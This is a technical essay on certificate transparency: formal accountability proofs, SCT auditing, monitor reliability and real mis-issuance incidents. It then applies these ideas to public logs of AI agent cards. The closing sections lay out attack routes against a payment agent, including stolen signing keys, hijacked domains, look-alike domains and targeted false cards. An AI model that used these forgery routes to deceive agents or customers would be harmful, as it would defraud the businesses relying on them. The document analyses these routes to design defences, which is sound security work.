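The public list can fail if the logs are dishonest. Suppose Harbour Trust, the fictional CA from the previous section, is now dishonest and issues a false certificate for `agents.alderpaper.example`. If the logs are honest, Alder Paper's monitor finds the entry and detects that the key is not the supplier's, and Alder Paper has Harbour Trust's signature as evidence. If the two logs that signed the SCTs are dishonest, they can each show the monitor a tree without the entry. The payment agent then accepts the certificate, a thief reads its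 messages, and none of the tests can identify who is at fault.

A dishonest monitor gives the same result, because it can find the entry and not report it. Alder Paper can't tell whether the monitor ignored the certificate or never found it.

### SCT auditing

When clients send a monitor the certificates they receive, the monitor no longer needs the logs to find them. In the model, a client sends the false certificate to an honest monitor. The monitor compares it with what Alder Paper has confirmed and blames Harbour Trust, whatever the logs contain. The monitor can also ask each log for an inclusion proof and blame any log that cannot supply one after the merge delay.

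Browsers don't query the logs directly, because that would reveal which sites people visit. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey by Google engineers, explains why a private query is hard to build. Browsers already check for phishing sites privately by keeping a compressed copy of a fairly short list and looking for a match. With SCTs, they would have to detect that an entry is missing from a list of billions. A browser that found a missing entry would also have to report it to someone who can act, such as the browser's maker.

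Chrome is the only major browser known to audit SCTs. In the original design, described in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (Stark and Thompson, 2020), users who had agreed to share security data sent Google a sample of the certificates from sites they visited. Google looked for these certificates in its own copies of the logs, so other log operators learned nothing about who had visited which site.

Treitz and Künnemann describe auditing as opt-in, but Google has since extended it. In *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, DeBlasio (2021) announced a plan to include everyone who had not turned off Safe Browsing, Chrome's protection against dangerous sites. In 2023 he confirmed that Chrome worked this way, in reply to another user's question in Wang's (2022) discussion thread, *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* By default, Chrome picks a few connections and, for each, sends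 Google a short prefix of the log entry's hash, which many entries share. It uploads the certificate only if the lookup shows that Google should have the entry but doesn't. Chromium's *sct_reporting_service.cc* (2020) still contained the code for both the opt-in and default methods in version 140 of the browser.

Chrome's auditing provides less than the proof does, because the monitor in the proof can check certificates against Alder Paper's real key. Google's monitor checks only whether the logs have published the certificates they promised to publish. If they have, Alder Paper's own monitor can find the false certificate. If they haven't, Google can blame the logs, but someone still has to show the certificate to Alder Paper before anyone can blame Harbour Trust.

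### The chance that an audit catches an attack

The proof covers only the certificates that clients send in. Let p be the chance that a client submits a given certificate, and n the number of times an attacker uses a false one. Each use escapes with probability 1 − p, so all n escape with probability (1 − p)^n, and

```text
chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^n

p = 1%,     n = 100       1 − 0.99^100      ≈ 63%
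p = 0.01%,  n = 100       1 − 0.9999^100    ≈  1%
p = 0.01%,  n = 10,000    1 − 0.9999^10000  ≈ 63%
```

Chrome samples at the lower rate, one connection in 10,000, as Chris Thompson of Google confirmed in reply to Lehmkuhl (2024) in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome*. At that rate, an attacker could use a false certificate against 100 people with a 99% chance of going undetected, even if all of them used Chrome with auditing on.

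The formula also treats each use as an independent draw, which isn't quite how Chrome works. In Stark and Thompson's design, the browser stores its decision about a certificate, so a user who visits the same site every day doesn't get a new chance of an audit each time. For users on the default settings, the browser picks one of the certificate's SCTs at random, which allows a few draws per certificate. An attacker who intercepts one person's traffic a hundred times therefore runs a much lower risk than the formula implies. Stark and Thompson also warned that attackers could avoid users who send reports, or block the reports for as long as they controlled the victim's network.

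Raising the rate would reduce privacy. Lehmkuhl pointed out that most visits go to popular sites, so the hash prefix often leaves only about two sites that a person is likely to have visited. DeBlasio agreed and said this would rule out a higher rate under the current scheme. In his view the auditor "isn't an effective tool against a targeted attack" but works well for catching logs that fail by accident. It had recently found that Sabre 2025h1, a log run by Sectigo, had issued SCTs for certificates it did not publish in time.

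### Gossip about checkpoints

Clients could send the monitor their log checkpoints instead of certificates. A checkpoint contains no website names, so clients can share it more freely. The monitor asks the log for a consistency proof between the client's checkpoint and its own. If the log has given the client and the monitor conflicting trees, it cannot produce that proof, and the monitor can blame the log for the split view.

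But the monitor cannot blame a CA this way. Tamarin found an attack in which a dishonest log shows a client a tree containing a certificate and shows the monitor a tree without it. The consistency proof fails, and the monitor correctly blames the log. The monitor has not received the certificate, so it cannot determine whether Harbour Trust issued a false one or the log hid a legitimate one. Gossip is therefore no better than plain certificate transparency for blaming CAs, and it still needs honest logs.

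Gossip is also awkward to deploy. Browsers have no standard way to contact each other, and many are behind home routers that block incoming connections. An IETF draft proposed passing the messages through websites, but the draft expired and, according to Treitz and Künnemann, nobody implemented it.

In their model, the client must also check that the certificate is in the tree before it passes the checkpoint on. To check, it requests an inclusion proof from the log, which reveals the site the user is visiting. This removes most of the privacy advantage over SCT auditing.

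Checking inclusion without gossip would not solve the problem either. A browser asks about one certificate, while a monitor downloads everything, so a dishonest log can tell them apart and show each a different tree. Treitz and Künnemann suggest that monitors could avoid detection by requesting inclusion proofs as browsers do, but existing monitors don't do this.

### Receipts that bind the monitor

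SCT auditing leaves the monitor as the one party everybody has to trust. To see whether that trust was avoidable, the researchers added their own mechanism. When a client submits a certificate, the monitor returns a receipt. The receipt is the monitor's signature over its own name, the certificate, and the certificate's chain. The client can refuse to continue without a receipt.

Suppose Alder Paper later discovers that somebody is using the Harbour Trust certificate and that its monitor never raised an alarm. If the client passes on the receipt, Alder Paper can prove that the monitor saw the certificate and did not report it. With this addition, Tamarin proves accountable authenticity even when CAs, logs and monitors are all dishonest.

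The proof applies only when the domain owner obtains both the certificate and the receipt. A client cannot easily send the receipt to the real Alder Paper, because identifying the real Alder Paper is the problem certificates are meant to solve. The researchers suggest that owners could occasionally pose as ordinary clients to test their monitors. Ordinary clients would also have to demand receipts, because otherwise the monitor could recognise a test by the demand. The researchers present receipts to show that such a mechanism is possible and have not developed them into a proposal for deployment.

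### How many log operators must be honest

Without an audit, a browser's user depends on the log operators. Here N is the number of operators that the browser trusts, and n is the number of SCTs it requires from different operators, not the number of times an attacker uses a certificate. An attacker who knows which browser the victim uses can choose any n operators from the list. To rule out an attack, at most n − 1 of them may be dishonest, which leaves

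```text
honest operators needed = N − (n − 1)

Chrome and Firefox:  7 − (2 − 1) = 6
Safari:              8 − (2 − 1) = 7
```

Any two colluding operators can hide a certificate. Adding an operator to the list raises the number that must be honest, because the attacker has one more to choose from. Requiring SCTs from three different operators instead of two would lower that number for Chrome to five.

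Website owners can do little about this. A server must present its certificate before it knows which browser is connecting, so it needs SCTs that all the main browsers accept. Since the browsers' lists are nearly identical and Chrome has most of the market, Treitz and Künnemann conclude that Google in effect decides which logs everyone trusts.

### A weaker definition of accountability

Wrótniak, Leibowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Security for PKI Schemes*, had already proved accountability for certificate transparency, and also for ordinary certificates without logs. The apparent contradiction comes from their weaker definition of accountability. In their security game, the attacker tries to produce a false certificate that passes validation although no CA in its chain was responsible for it. Every certificate bears a CA's signature, so the attacker loses unless the signature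 scheme breaks.

That game assumes somebody already holds the false certificate. Treitz and Künnemann also ask whether anyone ever discovers it, a step where a dishonest log can interfere. They object, too, that the game can assign blame only to CAs, and to only one of them, so it would not show that a second culprit had escaped blame.

The older work, however, has the advantage that Wrótniak and colleagues derive their results from assumptions about the underlying cryptography, whereas the Tamarin model assumes perfect cryptography. The two approaches largely agree on auditing, as Wrótniak and colleagues also show that either a certificate is visible in the log or an auditor can identify the log responsible.

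### Three conditions for assigning blame

The proofs that a CA will be blamed for its misconduct all depend on the same three conditions, which a log of agent cards would also have to meet.

Alder Paper knows its own keys, so it can tell whether Harbour Trust issued the certificate wrongly. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) notes that an auditor can prove cryptographically that a log deleted an entry, but a monitor cannot prove conclusively that a CA issued a certificate wrongly. The model therefore assumes that what the domain owner tells the monitor is true. In a real dispute, Alder Paper might be mistaken or lying.

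SCTs are enough to prove that a log broke its promise, but proving misconduct by a CA requires something the CA signed. An inclusion proof covers the contents of a pre-certificate but not the CA's signature on it. If logs stored only the contents, a dishonest log could make up an entry in the name of an honest CA, such as Harbour Trust, and get it blamed. RFC 6962 therefore requires logs to keep the full chain of signed certificates too. In the model, a missing or invalid chain counts as misconduct by the log, since nobody can show which CA was responsible.

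The monitor must receive the statement that the client relied on, either through an honest log or directly from the client. Gossip does not meet this condition, because the monitor receives a checkpoint but not the certificate.

### What the models leave out

In Treitz and Künnemann's model, an honest CA never certifies the wrong key. The hijackings of the `.gh`, `.sl` and `.as` domains show that an honest CA can do so. Under the model's tests, the CAs would be to blame for those certificates, although Google did not blame them. A certificate for the impostor's domain, `alder-paper.example`, counts as true in the model and raises no alarm.

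The model also leaves out revocation, so it does not show whether clients stop accepting a false certificate once a monitor has found it. It does not show whether anyone will check certificates, either. Its guarantees apply only to certificates that a monitor has checked, so a domain owner who hires no monitor gets none of them.

The model does not cover punishment either. Hicks (2023) argues in *SoK*, a survey of systems based on public logs, that publishing information does not hold anyone accountable unless someone can impose sanctions. For web certificates, browser makers can do this by no longer trusting a CA or a log.

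## What certificate transparency has caught and missed

Formal proofs cannot establish how often people read the logs or what happens after someone finds a bad certificate. The evidence on both comes from incident reports, which are a biased sample because they cover only the certificates that someone found. Other fraudulent certificates may sit unrecognised among billions of log entries, or may never have been logged. Nobody can count the attackers who stayed away because they expected to be caught. The incidents therefore give no detection rate, but they show how long particular certificates went unnoticed, who noticed them, and what it took to get rid of them.

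### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte-branded certificate authority (CA) created a pre-certificate for `google.com` and `www.google.com` that Google had not requested. It was for an extended validation (EV) certificate, which also requires the CA to check the applicant's legal identity. Chrome had required CAs to log EV certificates since January, so the pre-certificate appeared in logs run by Google and DigiCert, where Google found it. On 18 September, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome had blocked the pre-certificate's key and that the pre-certificate came from an internal test at Symantec. It had been valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that anyone had been at risk.

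Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only certificate transparency logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 certificates for domains that nobody had ever registered.

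This is some of the best evidence in the system's favour, because outsiders with public data found certificates that Symantec had missed, even though the company had its own internal records and a strong reason to search them carefully. But the logs had not exposed the practice early. According to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of the company's confirmed failures, Symantec had been issuing such test certificates since April 2009. Chrome did not yet require CAs to log ordinary certificates, and Sleevi thought that logging them might have revealed the problem sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log everything it issued from 1 June 2016.

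Six weeks after that date, Symantec issued four certificates for `example.com`, a domain that belongs to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, reported them in January 2017 after ICANN confirmed to him that it had not authorised them. Symantec had already revoked them. Wilson reproduces Ayer's message in *Symantec*, an entry in Mozilla's bug tracker.

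Ayer also listed certificates that he could only call suspicious. Some named an organisation called "test" in a place called "test" in Korea. Two covered `test.com`, `test1.com` and nine similar domains, most of which belonged to unrelated owners. He did not contact those owners, many of whom were squatters, so he could not be sure the certificates were wrongly issued.

Investigators traced the certificates to CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to issue certificates under its name. Mozilla counts 127 confirmed cases at CrossCert. The certificates did not show which of Symantec's partners had issued them, but three of the four for `example.com` contained the name "Crosscert" in the field for the holder's organisation. The more serious findings came from audit reports and Symantec's answers to questions. CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in the issuing system, and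 nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, which Symantec did not notice until 2017. Another partner had let untrusted staff issue certificates. The log entries gave investigators a reason to look for these failures but could not have shown them.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

The network company Cloudflare runs a public resolver at the address 1.1.1.1, which translates names such as `alderpaper.example` into the numerical addresses that computers use. A device has to reach its resolver before it can look up any name, so the resolver's certificate must contain the numerical address. An attacker who had another certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept the traffic could send people to sites the attacker chose.

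Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for the IP address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes the incident. Each certificate was valid for a year and also covered other names, such as `test1.hr`, most of which nobody had registered. Fina said it had been testing its issuing system and had made an error entering the IP addresses. It also said the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Its records showed no hijacking of internet routes to 1.1.1.1, but it could not have detected interception close to the user.

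Fina had already revoked nine of the certificates when outsiders noticed them, five within about half an hour of issue and four after 19 to 42 days. The other three were still valid on 1 September 2025, when someone posted about a possible unauthorised certificate on Hacker News, a discussion site. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its programme for reporting security flaws, but its staff misjudged the importance of both. A message on a public mailing list reached the right team on 3 September. *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a detailed public complaint posted the same day, listed the serial numbers of the three live certificates.

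Cloudflare runs certificate logs, and it also runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates for their domains. It admits to three failures in watching its own:

- Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses.
- It had not built adequate filters, and it has so many names and certificates that its staff could not review the alerts by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

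A small company such as Alder Paper would have less trouble with the second and third, because it might see only a few new certificates a year. The first could affect an owner of any size.

Cloudflare calls the detection "a lucky one". The twelve certificates came to light only because Fina had logged its tests. Browsers require proof of logging, but most software that connects to resolvers does not. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, while Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not. An attacker could therefore have used an unlogged certificate from Fina to deceive resolver software on a Windows computer.

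After Zhang complained, others in the discussion searched the logs for more of Fina's mistakes. By the next day, they had found a certificate for 2.2.2.2, which is registered to Oracle, and others for addresses on private networks. Old log entries can thus become useful once somebody has a reason to check a particular CA.

### Logging, noticing and responding

After a bad certificate is issued, the CA and the log have to publish it, somebody has to recognise it as bad, and somebody has to block or revoke it. Publication is the quickest step, because older types of log promise to add an entry within 24 hours. The time taken by the other two steps varied widely.

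| Certificate | Issued | Time until an outsider noticed | What happened then |
|---|---|---|---|
| `google.com`, Symantec | 14 September 2015 | At most 4 days | Chrome blocked the key by 18 September |
| `example.com`, Symantec | 14 July 2016 | About 6 months | Symantec had already revoked it |
| 1.1.1.1, first certificate, Fina | 18 February 2024 | About 18 months | Fina had already revoked it, after 33 minutes |
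| 1.1.1.1, oldest one still valid, Fina | 24 May 2025 | About 99 days | Microsoft and Fina acted within 3 days |
| 1.1.1.1, last certificate, Fina | 26 August 2025 | About 6 days | Microsoft and Fina acted within 3 days |

The detection times for the 1.1.1.1 certificates end at the post on Hacker News. Cloudflare's team noticed the problem 54 hours later. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare declared an incident, and Fina revoked the last of them about nine hours after that.

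Newer logs publish entries within a minute, but that would have made almost no difference to Cloudflare, because its delay came from problems with its own alerts and inbox.

### Whether monitors find every certificate

Cloudflare's monitor failed even though the certificates were in public logs. Researchers had begun measuring such gaps several years earlier. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, first asked whether domain owners could read the logs themselves instead of relying on monitoring services. In 2018, even the smallest set of logs covering every certificate Chrome would accept grew by about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day, and few owners could keep up. Treitz now puts the number of new certificates at tens of millions a day.

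The researchers then tested five services that let owners search for certificates. In October 2018 they looked up the 1,000 most popular websites in a public ranking, and in January 2019 they looked up 5,000 lower-ranked sites. They had no complete list of each site's certificates, so they pooled the results from all five services and counted how many of the pooled certificates each service had missed. The pool for the top 1,000 sites held 382,051 certificates.

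| Monitor | Missing, top 1,000 sites | Missing, sites ranked from 500,000 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 0.8% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 0.9% |
| Google | 52.3% | 6.7% |

A certificate that all five services missed would not appear in the pool, so the real gaps might have been larger. Li and colleagues traced some of the gaps to specific faults. The service crt.sh had left some records unprocessed for over a year. Google's monitor often failed to return certificates that the logs held only as pre-certificates. Censys attributed its gaps to problems during a data migration.

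Ayer disputes the results for SSLMate. When Kimura (2023, *Reliability of Monitors*) asked on a mailing list whether anyone had fixed the problem, Ayer replied that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page answers and had counted certificates from CAs that browsers don't trust. He also said that their method of pairing pre-certificates with final certificates sometimes failed, so they counted one certificate as two and recorded a miss when a service returned only one of the pair. According to Ayer, the researchers could not produce any properly logged certificate that his service had actually missed.

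He has a business to defend, but his objections are specific, and they make the 47.1% figure hard to rely on. The pairing error may also have inflated Google's figure. The objections do not affect a smaller test, in which the researchers obtained 102 certificates for their own domains and so knew what each monitor should return. Four of the services, including SSLMate, returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's still lacked 21 about four weeks later. In early 2019, then, a good monitor probably found nearly all the certificates for an ordinary domain, while a bad one could miss a fifth of them without telling its users.

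*Certificate Transparency Revisited* (2024), by a group that includes several of the earlier researchers, describes a tool that automatically compares results from several monitors. In a 52-day trial and follow-up experiments with six monitors and about 6,000 domains, the tool found 14 potential faults in the monitors' design or software.

The 2019 study also reported that the monitors run by SSLMate, Google and Facebook matched searches against domain names only. Fina's certificates held 1.1.1.1 in a separate field for IP addresses, so a search of that kind could miss them even if the monitor had a perfect copy of every log.

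### Alerts that an owner can check

An owner who hears nothing from a monitor can't tell whether there was nothing to report. One participant in Kimura's discussion thought this was a matter for the contract between the owner and the monitor. Li and colleagues suggested testing monitors regularly with certificates issued for the purpose. Either measure would give the owner some recourse or reassurance, but the owner still couldn't be sure on any given day that the monitor hadn't failed to report a certificate.

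Dahlberg and Pulls (2018), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed a way to prove it. Each time a log adds a batch of certificates, it also builds a second, smaller Merkle tree of that batch alone. It sorts this tree by domain name, written backwards so that all the names under one domain are next to each other, and puts the root hash in its signed checkpoint. Suppose a batch has four certificates and none is for Alder Paper:

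```text
entry 0   example.acorncafe
entry 1   example.aldermanlaw
                                 <- example.alderpaper would be here
entry 2   example.birchtools
entry 3   example.cedarbank
```

The monitor sends Alder Paper entries 1 and 2, along with the hashes of entries 0 and 3. Alder Paper hashes the two entries to get h1 and h2 and computes the root:

```text
h01  = H(h0, h1)
h23  = H(h2, h3)
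root = H(h01, h23)
```

If the result matches the signed root, entries 1 and 2 are adjacent, so there can't be a certificate in Alder Paper's name between them. If the batch contained one, the monitor would have to send it with the entries on either side. The log also numbers its checkpoints, so Alder Paper would notice if the monitor skipped a batch.

The method needs little bandwidth or computation. Dahlberg and Pulls estimate that an owner would receive about 24 Kb of proofs per log each day. One processor core with a fast connection could serve 288 million owners of domains in a large Google log. The owner no longer has to trust the monitor but still depends on the log. A dishonest log could leave a certificate out of the sorted tree, so at least one honest party has to compare that tree with the full batch, and somebody still has to check for split views. The proof also covers only names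 under `alderpaper.example`, so it would not reveal a certificate for the impostor's `alder-paper.example`.

No log is known to offer this, because the sorted tree's root needs an extra field in the checkpoint, and only version 2 of the protocol, which has not been adopted, provides one. As of 2026, owners who receive no alerts from a monitor still have to trust that it has found nothing.

### What the logs reveal to attackers

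Attackers can read a public log too. Certificates contain full domain names such as `staging.alderpaper.example`, which a company may not have meant to make public.

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues (2018), in *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, tested how quickly anyone would use the domain names published in certificate transparency logs. They created eleven subdomains with random 12-character names and revealed them only by obtaining certificates. Computers first looked up the names between 73 seconds and just over three minutes after the log entries appeared. Somebody tried to connect to nine of the eleven websites within about two hours. One machine, on a network known for ignoring complaints about abuse, probed 30 ports, the numbered points at which a computer accepts connections.

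Some of the lookups came from a company that collects threat data, so not all of them were hostile. Eleven names are too few to estimate how often a newly logged site comes under attack. But the experiment shows that strangers check the logs almost in real time, much faster than Cloudflare checked them for its own address.

The logs also help people guess names that are not in them. Scheitle and colleagues combined common prefixes from logged certificates with known domains and tested the resulting 210.7 million candidates. They found 18.8 million working names, of which only 1.1 million were on a large existing list. Symantec once ran a log that hid subdomains, and engineers have tried to standardise a way to mask them. A domain owner can also request a wildcard certificate, which doesn't list individual names.

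Defenders can use the public logs too. The researchers used simple pattern matching and a check by eye to find over 126,000 names in the logs that seemed to imitate Apple, PayPal, Microsoft, Google or eBay. Alder Paper's monitor could look for imitations of `alder-paper.example` in the same way.

### How detection led to a remedy

As Treitz notes, the design of certificate transparency doesn't cover what happens after detection. In 2015 Google was unusually well placed to act. Chrome's rule had put the pre-certificate in the logs, Google's staff were watching for its own names, and Google could block the key in its own browser. Other owners have to persuade somebody else to act. Cloudflare asked Fina to revoke its certificates and Microsoft to block them. Mozilla could not threaten to remove Fina from its list of trusted CAs, because Fina had never been on it. Its representative could only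 host the discussion and encourage Fina to publish an incident report.

Publication alone did not lead to a penalty, even for Symantec. The company's audit reports for 2015 had already disclosed that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody had reviewed certain system logs. Mozilla admits that it did not object when it received the reports. The browser makers moved to distrust Symantec's certificates only after Ayer's discovery and the investigation that followed. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) cites "a continuing pattern of issues over the past several years".

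The penalty was severe but slow, because every affected website needed time to replace its certificate. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome first rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. It then rejected those issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Google had made Symantec log every certificate. Chrome 70 began rejecting the rest in October 2018, three years after the pre-certificate for `google.com`. By then Symantec had decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building a new system that browsers would trust.

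Cloudflare has urged anyone whose list of trusted CAs includes Fina to review whether it belongs there, and to consider requiring every CA on the list to log its certificates. Alder Paper can watch the logs for its own name, but it depends on browser makers and operating system vendors to make CAs use those logs and to punish the ones that issue bad certificates.

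## What a log of agent cards could reveal when no recognised issuer stands behind them

Certificate transparency relies on domain owners to recognise bad certificates and on browser makers to act against the CAs that issue them. Alder Paper writes its own agent card, so there is no CA to complain about, and no company controls the software that reads cards the way Google controls Chrome. Anyone building similar logs for agent cards has to find somebody else to do these jobs.

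### The Claimant Model

Google's transparency team, TrustFabric, has a method for working out who does what in such a system. It dates from a time when engineers designed new logs by copying certificate transparency and modifying it. *Claimant Model In-Depth*, part of the documentation for Trillian, Google's open-source log software, warns that any difference from certificate transparency in the parties or their motives could undermine the copy's security.

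In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a claimant makes a claim in a signed statement, and a believer relies on the claim to take an action that it would not take if the claim were false. A verifier can find out whether the claim is true and reports false claims to an arbiter, who can warn believers or act against the claimant. One organisation can fill several of these roles, and several organisations can share a role.

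| Role | Web certificate | Self-published agent card |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | A CA | Whoever signs the card, normally the publisher |
| Claim | The CA has authority to certify this key for this domain | Alder Paper issued this card, and its agent has these skills |
| Statement | The certificate | The signed card |
| Believer | The browser | The client, such as the payment agent |
| Action | Connects to the website | Hands over a task or pays an invoice |
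| Verifier | The domain owner | The publisher, for who issued the card; customers or testers, for the skills |
| Arbiter | The browser maker | No fixed body |

Alder Paper is both the claimant and the verifier for its agent cards, whereas certificates have a separate party in each role. Trillian's documentation describes the same overlap in logs of software signatures, where the owner of a signing key also checks the log for signatures it did not make. This check works against someone who steals the key, because the owner wants to catch them, but not against false claims made by the owner.

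A log lets the verifier find claims without the believer's help. Under Trillian's rule, an honest verifier must eventually check every claim that an honest believer relies on. The log's signed checkpoint commits the operator to a list of entries but does not show whether those entries are true.

The model also sets three requirements that many agent cards would fail. The claimant must sign the statement, but A2A makes signing optional. A reader must be able to work out the claim from the statement alone, but publishers can omit the `provider` field, and a card without it may not name the company it supposedly comes from. The claim must also be falsifiable, and a claim like "fast, friendly invoicing" can't be proven false.

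Trillian adds that the model is of little use when the believer would trust a claim from anyone. A client that picks whichever agent has the best description is such a believer. A log cannot protect the client from forged names if the client ignores the name on the card.

### Three claims in one card

Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* works through an example that resembles Alder Paper's situation. PhoneCo, a fictional phone maker, signs and logs its own software updates. It worries about key theft because someone stole a competitor's key and used it to release malicious updates. PhoneCo claims that each update has a certain hash, that no other update has the same version number, and that the update works and has no known security holes. Only PhoneCo can say whether it released an update with a particular hash. Anyone can spot a repeated version number, and an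 outside security company can look for malware.

An agent card can be divided in a similar way:

- This key speaks for Alder Paper.
- Alder Paper issued this card.
- The agent has these skills.

Alder Paper can deny that a key is its own, but the denial means little unless people agree on which company "Alder Paper" refers to. Two firms with that name could trade legally in different countries, and neither could show that the other's card was a forgery. A log can protect a domain name such as `alderpaper.example` much better than a company name, because a domain name has only one rightful holder at a time.

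Alder Paper checks whether it issued a card by comparing the card's hash with its own records, and nobody else can do this with authority. The company therefore needs a complete list of its cards, which takes more work if its server rewrites the card and signs it again for each request, as AG2's framework can. PhoneCo's search for repeated version numbers would not help, because the `version` field in an A2A card gives the version of the agent, not the card, so Alder Paper can legitimately issue several cards with the same number.

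Disowning a card doesn't prove it was forged. If a customer loses money because of a card signed with Alder Paper's real key, the company can say that a thief had the key. An outsider can't tell whether this is true or whether Alder Paper regrets what it published. In a dispute over a web certificate, investigators can at least compare the owner's account with the CA's records. The dates in a log of cards help somewhat, because a denial made an hour after the entry appeared is more believable than one made after a customer complained.

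Alder Paper cannot independently verify its own skills. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call agent cards "fundamentally self-claims" and point out that recording them on a public blockchain does not make them accurate. Outsiders can check some of these claims more easily than others. Any customer with an order number can test whether the agent returns the right invoice, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether it deletes customer data after use. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that other parties may be unable to assess such claims, though they can sometimes judge the work itself, for instance by testing code an agent has written.

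Outside certifiers could check the rest, but only if they do their job. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that websites with TRUSTe certification were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. A log would have recorded TRUSTe's certificates whether or not the company had done any checking.

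Allen and colleagues describe a more technical option, in which a language model inspects and scores an agent's private code inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which program it ran. The score is tied to the code's hash, so a customer can check that the running agent has the same hash without seeing the code. The researchers do not settle how well these audits would withstand code written to fool them.

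Someone other than the publisher can also write the description. In *Cartograph* (2026), a system for finding tools that agents can use, the registry's operator writes and signs the description of each tool server. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. The operator is therefore the one making the claim, and the publisher can object if it is wrong. This also makes it harder for publishers to flatter their own tools, although a third party's description still doesn't show whether a tool works.

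Separating the claims lets each one have its own evidence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) likewise argues that public ledgers make particular claims auditable but don't remove the need for trust. A payment claim can point to a transaction, and a service claim to a signed delivery receipt. A log entry for Alder Paper's card would be evidence about who issued the card, and customers would look elsewhere for evidence about the skills it lists.

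### Eight ways to mislead the payment agent

Suppose a public log accepts any signed card. Alder Paper submits every card it issues, and its monitor searches new entries for the company's name and domain. A strict client accepts a card only if it comes with an inclusion proof, while a lenient client also accepts cards that are not in the log.

If an intruder changes the agent's address in a registry's copy of Alder Paper's card, the altered copy has a different hash and therefore no inclusion proof. Strict clients, which require that proof, reject it. If the intruder signs the copy with a new key and logs it, Alder Paper's monitor finds a card that the company never issued. If the intruder doesn't log it, lenient clients still accept it because they don't require a log entry, and Alder Paper's monitor doesn't detect it. The log adds little for customers that already hold Alder Paper's key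 and require a valid signature, because they would reject the copy anyway.

**An intruder who breaks into the web host** can replace the card at its source. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues consider this more serious than a newly registered fraudulent domain, because customers may have already vetted Alder Paper and put it on a list of approved suppliers. If the server also hosts the public key, the intruder can replace that too and sign the new card with the matching private key. To reach strict clients, the intruder has to log the card, and the monitor then finds an unfamiliar key. If the intruder targets only lenient clients, no log entry appears. Anyone can still detect the change by regularly comparing the live card with Alder Paper's latest log entry, unless the intruder shows the false card only to selected clients.

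**A thief steals the signing key.** The thief's cards pass every signature check. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* notes that with signatures alone, a company cannot see a malicious update that a thief sends to one targeted user. A log helps most in this case. If clients are strict, the thief has to publish the card in the log, where Alder Paper finds a hash that is not in its records. It can then assume its key is compromised and replace it, as PhoneCo's security team would. If clients are lenient, the thief can send the card to the payment agent alone, and Alder Paper may learn of it only when an invoice goes unpaid. After discovering the theft, Alder Paper still has to get clients to stop accepting the old key, and A2A's signing rules provide no way to tell them.

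**Attackers who hijack the domain** can pass any test of domain control, as they did with Google's domains under `.gh`. They get a web certificate for `alderpaper.example`, publish a card with a new key, and log it. Alder Paper may receive two warnings, one from its certificate monitor and one from its card monitor. Outsiders see only that the domain has a new key, which could be an ordinary replacement. Clients could require the old key to sign the new one, but then an owner who had lost the old key could never replace it. If clients accept unlogged cards, the attackers can leave the card out of the log, and only the certificate might reveal the attack.

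A fraudster who registers the look-alike domain `alder-paper.example` can get a card logged without breaking into anything, because the card has a valid signature for that domain. Alder Paper can find the card by searching the log for its own name as well as its domain. Cards are more useful than most web certificates for this search, because a card meant to pass for Alder Paper's will usually mention the company. A misspelling or a similar letter from another alphabet could still defeat a simple search. If clients accept unlogged cards, the fraudster can avoid the search by not logging the card.

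**Clients may get different cards.** Alder Paper may legitimately show extra skills to logged-in customers, while an intruder may show a false card only to the payment agent. Strict clients would reject any version that isn't in the log, so the intruder would have to log the false card, and Alder Paper could find it there. If Alder Paper itself misled one customer, other customers would have to notice the misleading card. Lenient clients would accept a targeted card even if it never appeared in the log.

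Publishing every version would also reveal the private cards. The log could instead store only their hashes, as Trillian's *Transparent Logging* suggests when full public access to the data is inappropriate. Alder Paper could still recognise its own cards, but other customers could not read them. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) describes a card that reveals different fields in different contexts, such as "public" and "internal", so a single log entry might cover several legitimate versions.

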